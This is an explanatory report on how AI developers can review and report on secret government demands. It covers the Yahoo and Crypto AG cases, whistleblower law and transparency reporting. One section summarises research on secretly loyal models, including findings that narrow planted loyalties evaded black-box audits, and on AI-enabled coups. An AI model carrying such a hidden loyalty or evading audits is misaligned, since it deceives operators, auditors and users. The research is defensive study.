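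Stamos left for Facebook in June. According to Reuters, he explained to his team that executives had made a decision harmful to users' security without consulting him, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. The Intercept's source thought the danger was greater, because an outsider who took control of the program could have read everyone's mail. The source blamed the lack of a security review.

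Hackers look for such openings. In 2024, US officials said hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information collected under court-ordered surveillance.

### Where the accounts of Yahoo differ

The main dispute is whether Yahoo built something new. Government officials told the New York Times that it had adapted its existing filter for spam, malware and images of child abuse. The former employees who spoke to Motherboard and The Intercept replied that the security team would not have noticed a small change to a filter. All these sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them were the same person. The officials had reason to make the scanning sound routine, and former employees may have had reason to make it sound reckless. Both accounts could be partly right if Yahoo used the old filter to find the messages and new software to copy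 and store them.

Motherboard also couldn't establish whether Yahoo's engineers wrote the program or the government supplied it. The New York Times described the target as a state-sponsored terrorist organization, while Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) described it as one person or a small team working for a foreign government.

Stamos's reasons for leaving are less clear than the first reports suggested. *Marissa Mayer Is Being Scapegoated for Yahoo's Cyber Scandals* (Sonnenfeld, 2016) says Stamos stayed for three or four months until he got a better offer, which is hard to reconcile with the scanning's discovery in May and his departure in June. Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government* describes an earlier quarrel, in which Mayer and other executives refused to make all users reset their passwords. The scanning may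 have been only one of several grievances.

Sonnenfeld also suggested, without giving evidence, that Stamos may not have known about the program because he lacked a security clearance. Even if he was right, Yahoo could have asked the government to clear Stamos or one of his deputies before the program went live. The government had its own reason to agree, because an intruder who read the stored emails could have learned whom it was watching.

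Yahoo called the original report misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems." Fortune (2016) reported that critics noticed this did not rule out an earlier program. The New York Times' source said the collection had ended by then. The evidence that Yahoo excluded its security team comes from former employees, but Yahoo did not address it in its statement.

### Crypto AG

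Yahoo's security team found the program within weeks. Engineers at Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, suspected for years that something was wrong with their products but could not fix it.

The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Friendly governments got secure versions. Only one member of the company's new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters uncovered the arrangement in 2020 from the agencies' classified histories. The Daily Herald also ran the Post's account, under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

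Executives often let the engineers believe that the encryption designs came from Siemens, a German company that advised the firm. That explanation did not account for the designs' obvious flaws or for why managers stopped engineers from repairing them. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, who worked in research, concluded that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original. Peter Frutiger, another engineer, apparently fixed the machines of customers in Syria without permission. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

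Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unbreakable. The company had built it into 50 machines before executives noticed. The executives sold those machines to banks and restored the weak design in the rest. When such decisions became hard to defend, Wagner told some researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." They assumed that the German government had imposed limits, and this seemed to quiet them.

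The agencies wanted someone who could answer the engineers' questions with more authority. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected Swedish mathematician, and the company made him its scientific adviser. He met NSA and German experts every six weeks and brought back their designs. His prestige kept colleagues from challenging him. The partners also decided that a rigged algorithm must pass the usual statistical tests and that any weakness someone found must look like human error.

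Employees who did not know about the secret arrangement ran some of the greatest risks. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know he was selling rigged equipment, and held him for nine months.

An AI developer with independent owners resembles Yahoo more than Crypto AG, whose owners wanted the weakness. But Crypto AG's engineers found the flaws, and failed because they reported to people who were protecting the secret. A developer therefore needs reviewers who can take a problem to someone outside the project.

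### What each team would need to know

An agency might ask an AI developer for a modified model, weaker safeguards, hidden behavior, or logs the company would normally delete. The table shows the minimum each review team would need to know.

| Demand | Alignment | Security | Evaluation | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified model, such as one trained to help with hacking | What the training changed, and whether the change could carry over into other models | Where the weights are and who can copy them | That this version exists, with access to test it | How to tell its output from that of a stolen model |
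| Weaker safeguards for one customer | Nothing, unless the change involves retraining | Which accounts have the exception, and until when | Which filters are off | Which alerts to expect and whom to call |
| Hidden behavior, such as secretly flagging certain users | What triggers it and what it does | Who can switch it on or change it | The trigger, because ordinary tests may never set it off | How to shut it down |
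| Retained logs | Usually nothing | Where the copies are and who can read them | Usually nothing | That the copies exist, in case someone breaks in |

Suppose a developer turns off its hacking filter for one agency's account. The staff who monitor for misuse see the account producing attack code and suspend it, perhaps in the middle of an operation. If a manager tells them to ignore the account, a thief who steals its password can work undisturbed. It would be better to tell them, "This account may generate attack code until March 1. Call the duty lawyer if anyone uses it from an address not on this list." The monitoring staff can then do their job without learning which agency has the account or why.

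Fewer people need to review retained logs. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI announced the order and said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data. A company under a secret order could limit access in the same way, with security clearances for the team if necessary.

A demand to build hidden behavior into a public model is the hardest to review, because every reviewer who learns of it must either object or help deceive users. Anyone else who discovers what triggers the behavior may be able to exploit it. A developer should refuse an informal request to add such behavior and challenge a binding order in court.

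If a company's rules already require security approval before new code runs on its servers, the company can more easily argue that it needs a reviewer to comply with a secret order. With such a rule, Yahoo's executives could have told the court that they could not safely install the program without someone from Stamos's team.

### Secret loyalties

Some researchers want more people inside AI companies to be informed because they fear a few people could secretly take control of a powerful model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company.

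In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such models, if loyal to one leader, could do much of the work for which a coup has normally required many soldiers and officials. Relying on those people has been an obstacle to seizing power, because any of them might refuse or warn others. The three also worry about leaders who have exclusive access to the strongest models, and recommend that developers test for secret loyalties and share information about their models' capabilities with more people.

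A classified project could provide cover for planting such a loyalty, because a small team would already be altering a model that its colleagues may not ask about. Tests that examine only the model's responses might not reveal it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models with narrow secret loyalties and tried five such tests, including direct questioning and automated audits. The tests detected little, while checks of the training data worked better. The experiment is not evidence that any government has hidden a loyalty in a model.

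Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, takes the danger seriously but considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals by accident. A person who plants a secret loyalty probably has to give written instructions to an AI research system, and the company can monitor those instructions. There are perhaps 25 likely beneficiaries, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training. A single actor is also unlikely to corrupt every developer's models, so one company's model can check another's. But Banerjee doubts that developers have the monitoring this defense requires.

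These defenses are weaker against the developer's own government. An agency can approach several companies at once, as the NSA did over cryptography, and the executives who agree to its request may control the monitoring logs. Investigators also cannot easily deter officials who believe they are acting lawfully.

The definition of "loyalty" depends on whose interests a model's outputs serve and doesn't require the model to feel anything. It can therefore apply to a language model, although one reader of Banerjee's essay objected that the term is hard to apply to something without a person's continuity. The risk of leaks is a more practical objection. Developers can limit that risk by letting few people change a model and more people inspect the changes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to the training process, including for executives.

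A developer can accept the case for informing reviewers without believing the coup scenario, which is still a forecast. Yahoo's secret program reportedly created a serious security flaw even though nobody there was trying to seize power.

### Cleared researchers and classified tests

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." Before the deal, a source cited in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* said the company wanted these researchers to track how the military used its technology and advise the government on risks. Axios expected the Pentagon to resist, because officials objected to private companies having too much influence over their work. The clauses that OpenAI published don't define "in the loop" or give the researchers the power to stop anything.

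The arrangement could still be useful. OpenAI says its cloud deployment and filters let it verify independently that the military stays within the agreed limits. A cleared researcher could confirm that the filters are on, examine what they block and test the military's version directly. But the need-to-know rule lets an agency withhold the details of a mission, and the researcher can't see what a commander does with the model's answers. Uncleared colleagues have to trust a person who may be able to say only "I have no objection." There appears to be no public evidence yet that these researchers have caught or prevented a misuse.

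Classified tests have a better record, at least for nuclear weapons. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous weapons knowledge. Uncleared researchers can't run these tests properly, because many of the correct answers are secret. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see, and the two organizations used it to build a filter. In early tests on artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95 percent of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones.

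Anthropic's uncleared staff could act on secret knowledge because NNSA had translated it into a form they could use. If an agency shares only "pass" or "fail," uncleared staff can't tell whether it asked hard questions. NNSA and Anthropic also wanted the same thing, which was for the models to refuse. But an agency buying a model to plan cyberattacks has an incentive to overlook the model's dangers, so someone other than the customer should run the test.

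### Independent reviewers, sealed records and public statements

A cleared reviewer from outside the project could have solved much of Yahoo's problem. Such a reviewer can check whether the work matches what the company approved and whether it creates new dangers. To check a modified model, the reviewer needs the training data and the record of changes as well as the finished model, since testing its answers may reveal little.

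The Justice Department's Inspector General offers some evidence that this can work. His staff could read classified files, did not report to the FBI, and exposed the abuse of exigent letters in public reports. But the reports came years after the abuse began, and Congress had ordered the review. A company's reviewer has less protection and depends on the company for a salary. A trusted expert can also be compromised, as at Crypto AG, where engineers deferred to Widman, who was secretly working for the agencies. Neither the project's managers nor the agency should choose the reviewer, and the company should appoint a new one every few years.

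Tamper-evident records help people check a decision later. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends secure logs, access controls, and audits of data and models. In a common log design, software calculates a short code from each entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. The company regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider, who learns nothing about the contents. When the secrecy ends, an inspector recalculates the codes and compares them with the deposited ones.

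This method works well for website certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity. In 2015 Google discovered through such public logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. A log at Yahoo could have shown whether someone deleted the security ticket. But the codes prove only that nobody changed an entry after the deposit. An executive could still write a false entry or leave one out, and reviewers may have to wait decades to read a classified log. The company should get the agency's approval before it sends codes from a classified system to an outsider.

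Finally, the company can publish an unclassified statement that a review took place. For example:

> Between March 3 and March 14, two cleared reviewers from outside the project tested the version of our model that we supply to a government customer. It met our standard for biological weapons but not our standard for cyberattacks, and the chief executive approved an exception until September 1.

Uncleared staff can't verify this statement, and it would mislead them if the reviewers lied or never saw the real model. It still gives them more information than "we take safety seriously" because it specifies what the reviewers tested, when, and what they found. The dates matter particularly. When Yahoo said the scanning "does not exist," readers could not tell whether it had existed the year before.

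### What developers' safety frameworks provide

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards the companies apply to powerful models. The provisions most relevant to this problem mostly treat governments as trusted customers or as authorities to warn. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says the company aims to inform the authorities if one of its models poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic has separately said since 2024 that it may adapt its usage restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

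Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, who then decide. Employees may request a summary of the results and the group's advice, with limits for highly sensitive information. Those limits could cover a classified version of a model, so employees who want to check that version might receive nothing.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses abuse of power more directly, telling Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A model ordered by an agency could be one of these.

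None of these provisions covers what the company will do if a government orders it to break its own framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves part of the same gap. It requires large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect national security, but it must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, so a developer that has made a secret exception can't safely claim that it always followed its framework.

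A developer could fill the gap with a short rule that it won't change a model or its safeguards in response to a government demand until a reviewer outside the project has examined the change. Only a named executive could approve an exception, in writing and with an end date. Having the rule in place before any demand arrived would give the company a reason to ask the agency for enough time and clearances to carry out the review, though the rule would not override a valid order.

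## Reporting wrongdoing when the facts are classified

A worker who learns of a secret demand may believe that it is unlawful or that the company is complying with it dangerously. Even if she is right, telling the wrong person can be a crime. She first needs to find out whether the facts are classified, covered by a nondisclosure order or only company-confidential, because that determines whom she may tell.

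Classified documents normally carry markings, and people bound by a nondisclosure order should have received a notice from the company's lawyers. Most other information is only company-confidential, even if a manager calls it secret. A worker who isn't sure whether a project is classified can ask the facility security officer without describing what she has found.

| What protects the facts | Who may receive the details | Who may not |
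|---|---|---|
| Classification | The responsible inspector general, the congressional intelligence committees, cleared supervisors responsible for the work | Reporters, uncleared colleagues, a personal lawyer without clearance |
| A national security letter's nondisclosure order | A lawyer advising on the letter, people needed to comply, anyone the FBI approves | Everyone else, probably including inspectors general and Congress |
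| Company confidentiality alone | Law enforcement, regulators, a personal lawyer, managers who can fix the problem | Usually reporters and competitors, though telling them is more likely to cost the worker her job than her freedom |

If two kinds of secrecy apply, as with a classified surveillance directive, she has to follow both sets of rules.

### Taking classified facts to an inspector general or Congress

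An inspector general investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency and reports to the agency's head and to Congress. A worker on an NSA contract would normally go to the NSA's inspector general, and a worker on a contract with a military command would normally go to the Defense Department's. The worker's first message should contain nothing classified. It could read, "I work for a contractor and want to report a possible violation of law. The details are classified. How can I give them to you securely?"

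A 1998 law lets whistleblowers report to Congress through an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that both government employees and contractors can use this route to report an "urgent concern." The term covers serious violations of law and serious abuses in intelligence activities, but not differences of opinion about policy. An engineer at a contractor could report that an agency is illegally reading Americans' messages, but could not use this route to argue that the company should stay out of military work.

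The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward it, the worker may contact the committees directly, after notifying the agency and getting instructions for doing so securely.

The procedure broke down in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. Congress has since amended the law so that the inspector general decides whether a complaint is urgent. Presidents can still remove inspectors general. In 2020 Trump dismissed the one who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and in January 2025 he dismissed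 the Defense Department's.

A worker can also report directly to a member of an intelligence committee. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. The executive branch has long argued that agencies may control how their employees take classified information to Congress, so starting with the inspector general is safer.

Giving classified information to a reporter is a crime, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed a news site one classified report on Russian election hacking, and in 2018 a court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

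### Protection for contractors' employees

Two federal statutes bar contractors from punishing employees for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels. *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. 3234) applies to intelligence contractors, but has covered their employees only since January 2018. Defense contractors come under 10 U.S.C. 4701.

| | Intelligence contractors (section 3234) | Defense contractors (section 4701) |
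|---|---|---|
| Agencies | CIA, NSA, four other named agencies, and any the president designates; not the FBI | Defense Department and NASA, except intelligence work |
| Approved recipients | Responsible supervisors at the company or agency, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence, the intelligence committees and their members | Company staff who handle misconduct, inspectors general, any member of Congress, contract officials, law enforcement, courts |
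| What the worker must reasonably believe | That the facts show a violation of federal law, mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public | Much the same, but mostly tied to a contract or grant |
| Remedy | Whatever procedure the president provides | Inspector general's investigation, possible reinstatement and back pay, then a jury trial |

The greatest difference is in the remedies. A defense contractor's employee has three years to complain to the inspector general. If the agency denies relief, or hasn't acted within 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court. For an intelligence contractor's employee, section 3234 provides only that "the President shall provide for the enforcement of this section." It gives her no express right to sue, so she depends on the executive branch to correct retaliation that its own officials may have wanted.

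Both statutes also allow a company to punish a worker at an official's request, but only if the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If an agency orders the company to take an engineer off a classified project, that order might therefore defeat her retaliation claim. A separate law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but she can't sue over the merits of a revocation.

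Some AI workers may have no protection under either statute. Receiving a surveillance order doesn't make a company or laboratory a contractor, and neither does agreeing to an informal request, such as the NSA's request to pause cryptography research. Employees could use section 3234 only if their employer also had a contract with the NSA or another listed agency. Section 4701 excludes intelligence offices within the Army, Navy and Air Force because they do intelligence work, and section 3234 doesn't name them.

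Whether section 4701 protects an employee may also depend on the form of the agreement. The section defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency," and it also covers grants. In 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI's subsidiary through an "other transaction," a flexible agreement for prototypes that federal law treats separately from ordinary procurement contracts and grants. A court might still apply section 4701, since Congress wanted to protect people who report misuse of defense money, but the company could argue that it doesn't apply. An engineer shouldn't have to lose her job before finding out whether she is protected. A developer can remove the doubt by guaranteeing all its staff the same protection in their employment contracts.

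Even a worker with a clear right to sue may be unable to prove her case. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a civil suit if disclosing it would harm national security.

### The reporting clause in secrecy agreements

The standard agreement for classified access, Standard Form 312, does not forbid all reporting, though people who receive clearances sometimes believe it does. It contains a statement that its terms "do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13)), federal officials may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against government employees unless it contains this statement. Contractors' employees also sign Standard Form 312.

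Some intelligence programs have their own nondisclosure agreements for people outside the government. These agreements must make clear that they don't bar disclosures to Congress or to an authorized official that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law."

The clause preserves existing rights but creates no new ones. It leaves the rules on classified information in place, so it wouldn't excuse an engineer who emailed secret test results to an uncleared congressional aide. An engineer whose copy of the agreement lacks the clause should ask a lawyer about the omission and not assume the whole agreement is void.

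A company's confidentiality agreement can't stop staff from using these routes. Federal contracting rules generally bar the government from hiring companies that forbid staff to report waste, fraud or abuse to the proper investigators.

### Reporting under a nondisclosure order

An engineer who retrieves records for a national security letter might see that the FBI has asked for more than the law allows, or that her employer has handed over messages the letter didn't cover. The federal statute governing these letters lets an "officer, employee, or agent" of the company consult an attorney about the letter. She can therefore hire her own lawyer instead of relying on the company's, whose client is her employer.

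The statute bans disclosure to "any person" and has no exception for Congress or inspectors general. She could reasonably argue that she should be able to tell the Justice Department's inspector general, who already has access to the FBI's records and has reported on its misuse of these letters, but no court appears to have accepted that argument. The safe course is to go to an inspector general or Congress only with permission from the FBI or a court. Her lawyer can ask the FBI for permission or urge the company to seek court review. The review statute gives that right to the letter's recipient, which is normally the company.

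This rule affected four Connecticut librarians whose organization, Library Connection, received a letter in 2005, when the statute had no exceptions. Congress was debating whether to renew the Patriot Act, which had expanded the FBI's power to issue such letters, and Attorney General John Ashcroft had earlier said that the act had not been used in libraries. George Christian (2007), the organization's director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that because of the order "there was no way we could respond." His colleague Janet Nocek wrote that they were "not allowed to testify to Congress," in an article excerpted in Free Government Information's *I Was Gagged By The Patriot Act*. The government stopped defending the order in April 2006, weeks after Congress renewed the act.

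Even under today's rules, a librarian in the same position would need permission to testify. Congress would be sensible to add an exception for the Justice Department's inspector general, who can keep a secret and has no reason to warn a suspect.

When a court has issued a gag order in a criminal case, the worker's lawyer should read the order and, if it doesn't allow a report, ask the judge to change it.

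### State AI laws and company-confidential facts

If the facts are confidential to the company but not classified, the worker has more choices. Federal trade secret law gives her immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). Several states also protect AI workers specifically.

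California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) forbids developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report certain dangers. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or another covered employee who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

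It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The term excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Employees who are not covered can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including those of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law.

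Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

Two provisions weaken SB 53 for government demands. The first is its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." If an agency lawfully uses a model to plan cyberattacks, an engineer can't rely on the catastrophic-risk provision to report the danger of those attacks. She may still be protected if she reasonably believes the activity is unlawful, because she needs only reasonable cause for her belief. The exclusion also shouldn't cover the developer's own carelessness. If the company stores the agency's version of the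 model where thieves could steal it, the danger comes from poor security, not from the government's lawful activity.

Under the second provision, if SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevails on that point. A contract that forbade staff to describe the work to state officials might therefore override their right to call the attorney general. The word "strictly" suggests that courts should read the exception narrowly, but an employee can't judge whether there is a conflict if she isn't allowed to see the contract. If a company believes that a contract limits these rights, it should tell the affected staff and direct them to a federal inspector general.

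Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of California's whistleblower rules, including the exclusion of lawful federal activity, and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. The two statutes require almost identical anonymous internal reporting processes, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's as going beyond California's approach. According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, the bill also extends Illinois's general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations of the new act.

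Connecticut has had a similar law since October 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has the same federal exclusion. Its maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company of this size. In California, the labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, and an employee can also sue for damages and ask a judge to block the retaliation.

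New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally protected whistleblowers who were contractors or corporate officers as well as employees, but the March 2026 amendments removed those protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law still protects workers. It is broader than SB 53 in that it covers independent contractors and serious dangers to public safety that fall well short of 50 deaths.

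The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects contractors and covers reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. But under Article 3 it does not affect national or EU law on "the protection of classified information." An engineer in Paris who wants to report classified facts must therefore check French secrecy law to find out who may lawfully receive them.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect workers who report AI security lapses or violations of federal law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the Senate's health and labor committee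 in support. The committee received the bill on May 15, 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Mark Klein

Mark Klein's experience shows that a worker without a security clearance can reveal a great deal with company documents but may be able to prove little. He worked for AT&T for more than 22 years. In 2002 a manager at his San Francisco office told him that an NSA agent was coming to interview another technician for a special job. In January 2003 Klein toured AT&T's building on Folsom Street and saw that technician fitting out a new room, 641A, which ordinary staff could not enter.

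Klein transferred to the building that October to look after its internet equipment. Through this work he obtained AT&T wiring documents, which showed that a device called a splitter copied the light signals in fiber-optic cables and sent the copies into the secret room. The cables carried traffic between AT&T and other networks, so the copies included messages from people who weren't AT&T's customers. An equipment list for the room included a machine that could sort through internet traffic at high speed. Colleagues told him about similar splitters in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego.

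Klein feared for his job and kept quiet, but he took copies of the documents when he retired in 2004. After the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance program in December 2005, he walked into the San Francisco offices of EFF, the digital rights group, which was already preparing to sue AT&T. He also gave the documents to the Los Angeles Times, which didn't publish the story. Its editor denied that government pressure was the reason, though he had spoken to the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA. The New York Times reported Klein's account in April 2006. Klein said he also approached Senator Dianne Feinstein's staff, without result. He went to Washington in 2007 to oppose immunity for the telephone companies, but no committee called him to testify.

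Klein gave EFF a sworn statement and about 140 pages of documents for *Hepting v. AT&T*. AT&T demanded the documents back as trade secrets. The judge let EFF keep them but ordered them sealed, and the public later saw redacted versions. The government didn't claim the documents were classified, which helps explain why it didn't prosecute Klein. The plaintiffs learned physical details from the documents that no newspaper had reported, and a former government internet expert concluded from them that AT&T had built equipment capable of mass surveillance.

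When the judge refused to dismiss the suit against AT&T, he relied on what the government and AT&T had publicly admitted, not on Klein's evidence. Congress then granted the immunity that ended the suit. EFF used the same evidence in a second case, *Jewel v. NSA*, against the government. In 2015 another judge ruled that Klein could not establish "the content, function, or purpose of the secure room" from his own knowledge. He had seen the cables enter the room but couldn't testify to what happened inside. The courts eventually dismissed that case too, largely because of state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022.

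Klein was right about the main point. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, the government acknowledged that it compelled American companies to help it collect communications from the internet's main cables. A court order for their help might have made the practice lawful from the beginning, but Klein could not check whether one existed.

A worker who followed his example today would take a considerable risk. California's laws would protect a report to the attorney general, but they don't generally cover giving an employer's documents to an advocacy group or a newspaper.

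### An engineer finds an unexplained change

Suppose an engineer in California without a security clearance compares two copies of her company's public chatbot and finds that one contains a small program that copies certain conversations to a storage system she can't open. The only explanation in the change record is "approved by legal."

She doesn't know whether she has found a crime, a lawful surveillance order or a break-in. When Yahoo's security team found an email scanner, it thought someone had broken in. She should note what she saw, where and when, and keep the note on the company's systems. She shouldn't try to open the storage, copy the program to her own laptop or ask about it in a channel that hundreds of people read. If the program serves a lawful investigation, asking there could expose it. If she copies files she has no right to take, she will give the company a reason to dismiss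 her.

She then asks the person who handles such reports, "Is this change authorized, and has anyone outside the project reviewed it?" If nobody authorized it, the security team treats it as an intrusion. If someone did, she may hear only that a cleared reviewer found it lawful. That is often enough, and she can stop without having learned a secret.

If an employee's manager tells her to forget what she saw, she should ask whether the matter is classified or under a court order, and ask for any instruction to stay silent to be put in writing. If a lawyer confirms that a national security letter is involved, she can consult her own attorney but should not tell anyone else without permission. If the program she saw copies conversations, that should concern her attorney, because national security letters can't be used to demand the content of messages.

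If the company confirms that the matter is classified but won't name the agency, the employee can't tell which contractor statute applies. She can report to a member of a congressional intelligence committee, who qualifies as a recipient under section 3234 and, as a member of Congress, under section 4701. Her first message should state only that she works for an AI developer and needs a secure way to report a possible violation of privacy law.

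If the matter is neither classified nor under an order, she can go to California's attorney general. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, so she doesn't have to prove that she is a "covered employee" or that the program could cause a catastrophe. Secretly giving customers' conversations to an agency without legal process could be illegal.

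Her report should describe what she observed and avoid guessing at the purpose. An investigator can check a statement like "This program copies conversations that contain certain words, and it first appeared on March 3." "The NSA is spying on our users" is a conclusion she can't support, and the company could use it to discredit the rest of her report.

### What an internal channel needs

Most workers will try their employer first, and the state laws already require large developers to provide an anonymous channel. For classified work, the company also needs someone to receive reports who has a clearance and a need-to-know for the project. Without such a person, a cleared employee who reports to the ethics office may commit a security violation, and section 3234 protects only "lawful" disclosures. The company should name at least two recipients, none of whom works on the project or sells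 to the agency, so that a worker can avoid anyone she suspects.

It should also give them formal responsibility for investigating misconduct in classified work. Section 3234 protects reports to a company supervisor "with responsibility for the subject matter," and section 4701 protects reports to staff whose job includes addressing misconduct. A written appointment makes it harder for the company to argue that a worker told the wrong person.

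Staff without security clearances also need a way to report concerns, because they may be the first to notice something odd. The online form should warn them to leave out classified details and offer a meeting in a secure room. Contractors and foreign employees should be able to use the form, even though many of them could never get a clearance.

The company should promise not to penalize anyone for asking in good faith whether something is authorized. State law doesn't fully guarantee this. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a covered employee in California may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. An engineer who finds a few strange lines of code may not yet have reasonable cause to believe anything is wrong. If she must gather evidence before she can safely ask, she will either search files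 she shouldn't open or say nothing.

Some such questions will expose secret projects, particularly if the answer confirms too much. The recipient can limit this risk by giving a standard reply within two working days: "We have checked what you reported and it is not an intrusion. You may still contact the outside authorities listed below." If the check finds a real intrusion, the security team takes over instead. The company's lawyers should approve the wording in advance, since even a reassurance could breach a strict nondisclosure order.

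On a project with six people, the details of an anonymous complaint may identify its author. The recipient should warn her of this before she gives those details, and should keep her name out of the quarterly report to directors. If the complaint is classified, directors with security clearance can receive the facts, and the rest of the board can learn that a complaint exists, how serious it is and whether it has been resolved.

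The company must also let staff bypass this channel, and should list the relevant inspectors general, the intelligence committees and the state attorney general on the same page as its own form. A worker who suspects the chief executive or general counsel needs to know where else she can report before she tells anyone at the company.

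## Telling investors and the public

Investors and the public usually learn of a confidential demand only if the company publishes something about it or somebody leaks it. Surveillance law restricts what a company can publish about secret demands for user data. Securities law and state AI safety laws, by contrast, can require a company to make disclosures or punish it for misleading ones.

### Counting secret demands in ranges

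A company under a nondisclosure order may still publish a rough count of the national security letters (NSLs) and foreign intelligence surveillance orders it has received. Federal law (50 U.S.C. § 1874) allows four formats for this count. Each also lets the company count "customer selectors," the email addresses and other identifiers the government used to pick out accounts.

| How often | What the company counts separately | Width of the ranges | Period covered |
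|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | NSLs, orders for content, orders for other data | 1,000, starting with 0–999 | Last 180 days for NSLs; surveillance orders at least 180 days old |
| Twice a year | The same categories | 500, starting with 0–499 | The same |
| Twice a year | Nothing; one combined total | 250, starting with 0–249 | Last 180 days |
| Once a year | Nothing; one combined total | 100, starting with 0–99 | A year that ended at least a year before publication |

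Suppose one developer received three NSLs about five accounts in 2025 and another received none. In January 2027, both can publish "0–99" for letters and "0–99" for accounts, so a reader can't tell the two companies apart. The first developer would have to have received 97 more letters in 2025 for its letter range to change.

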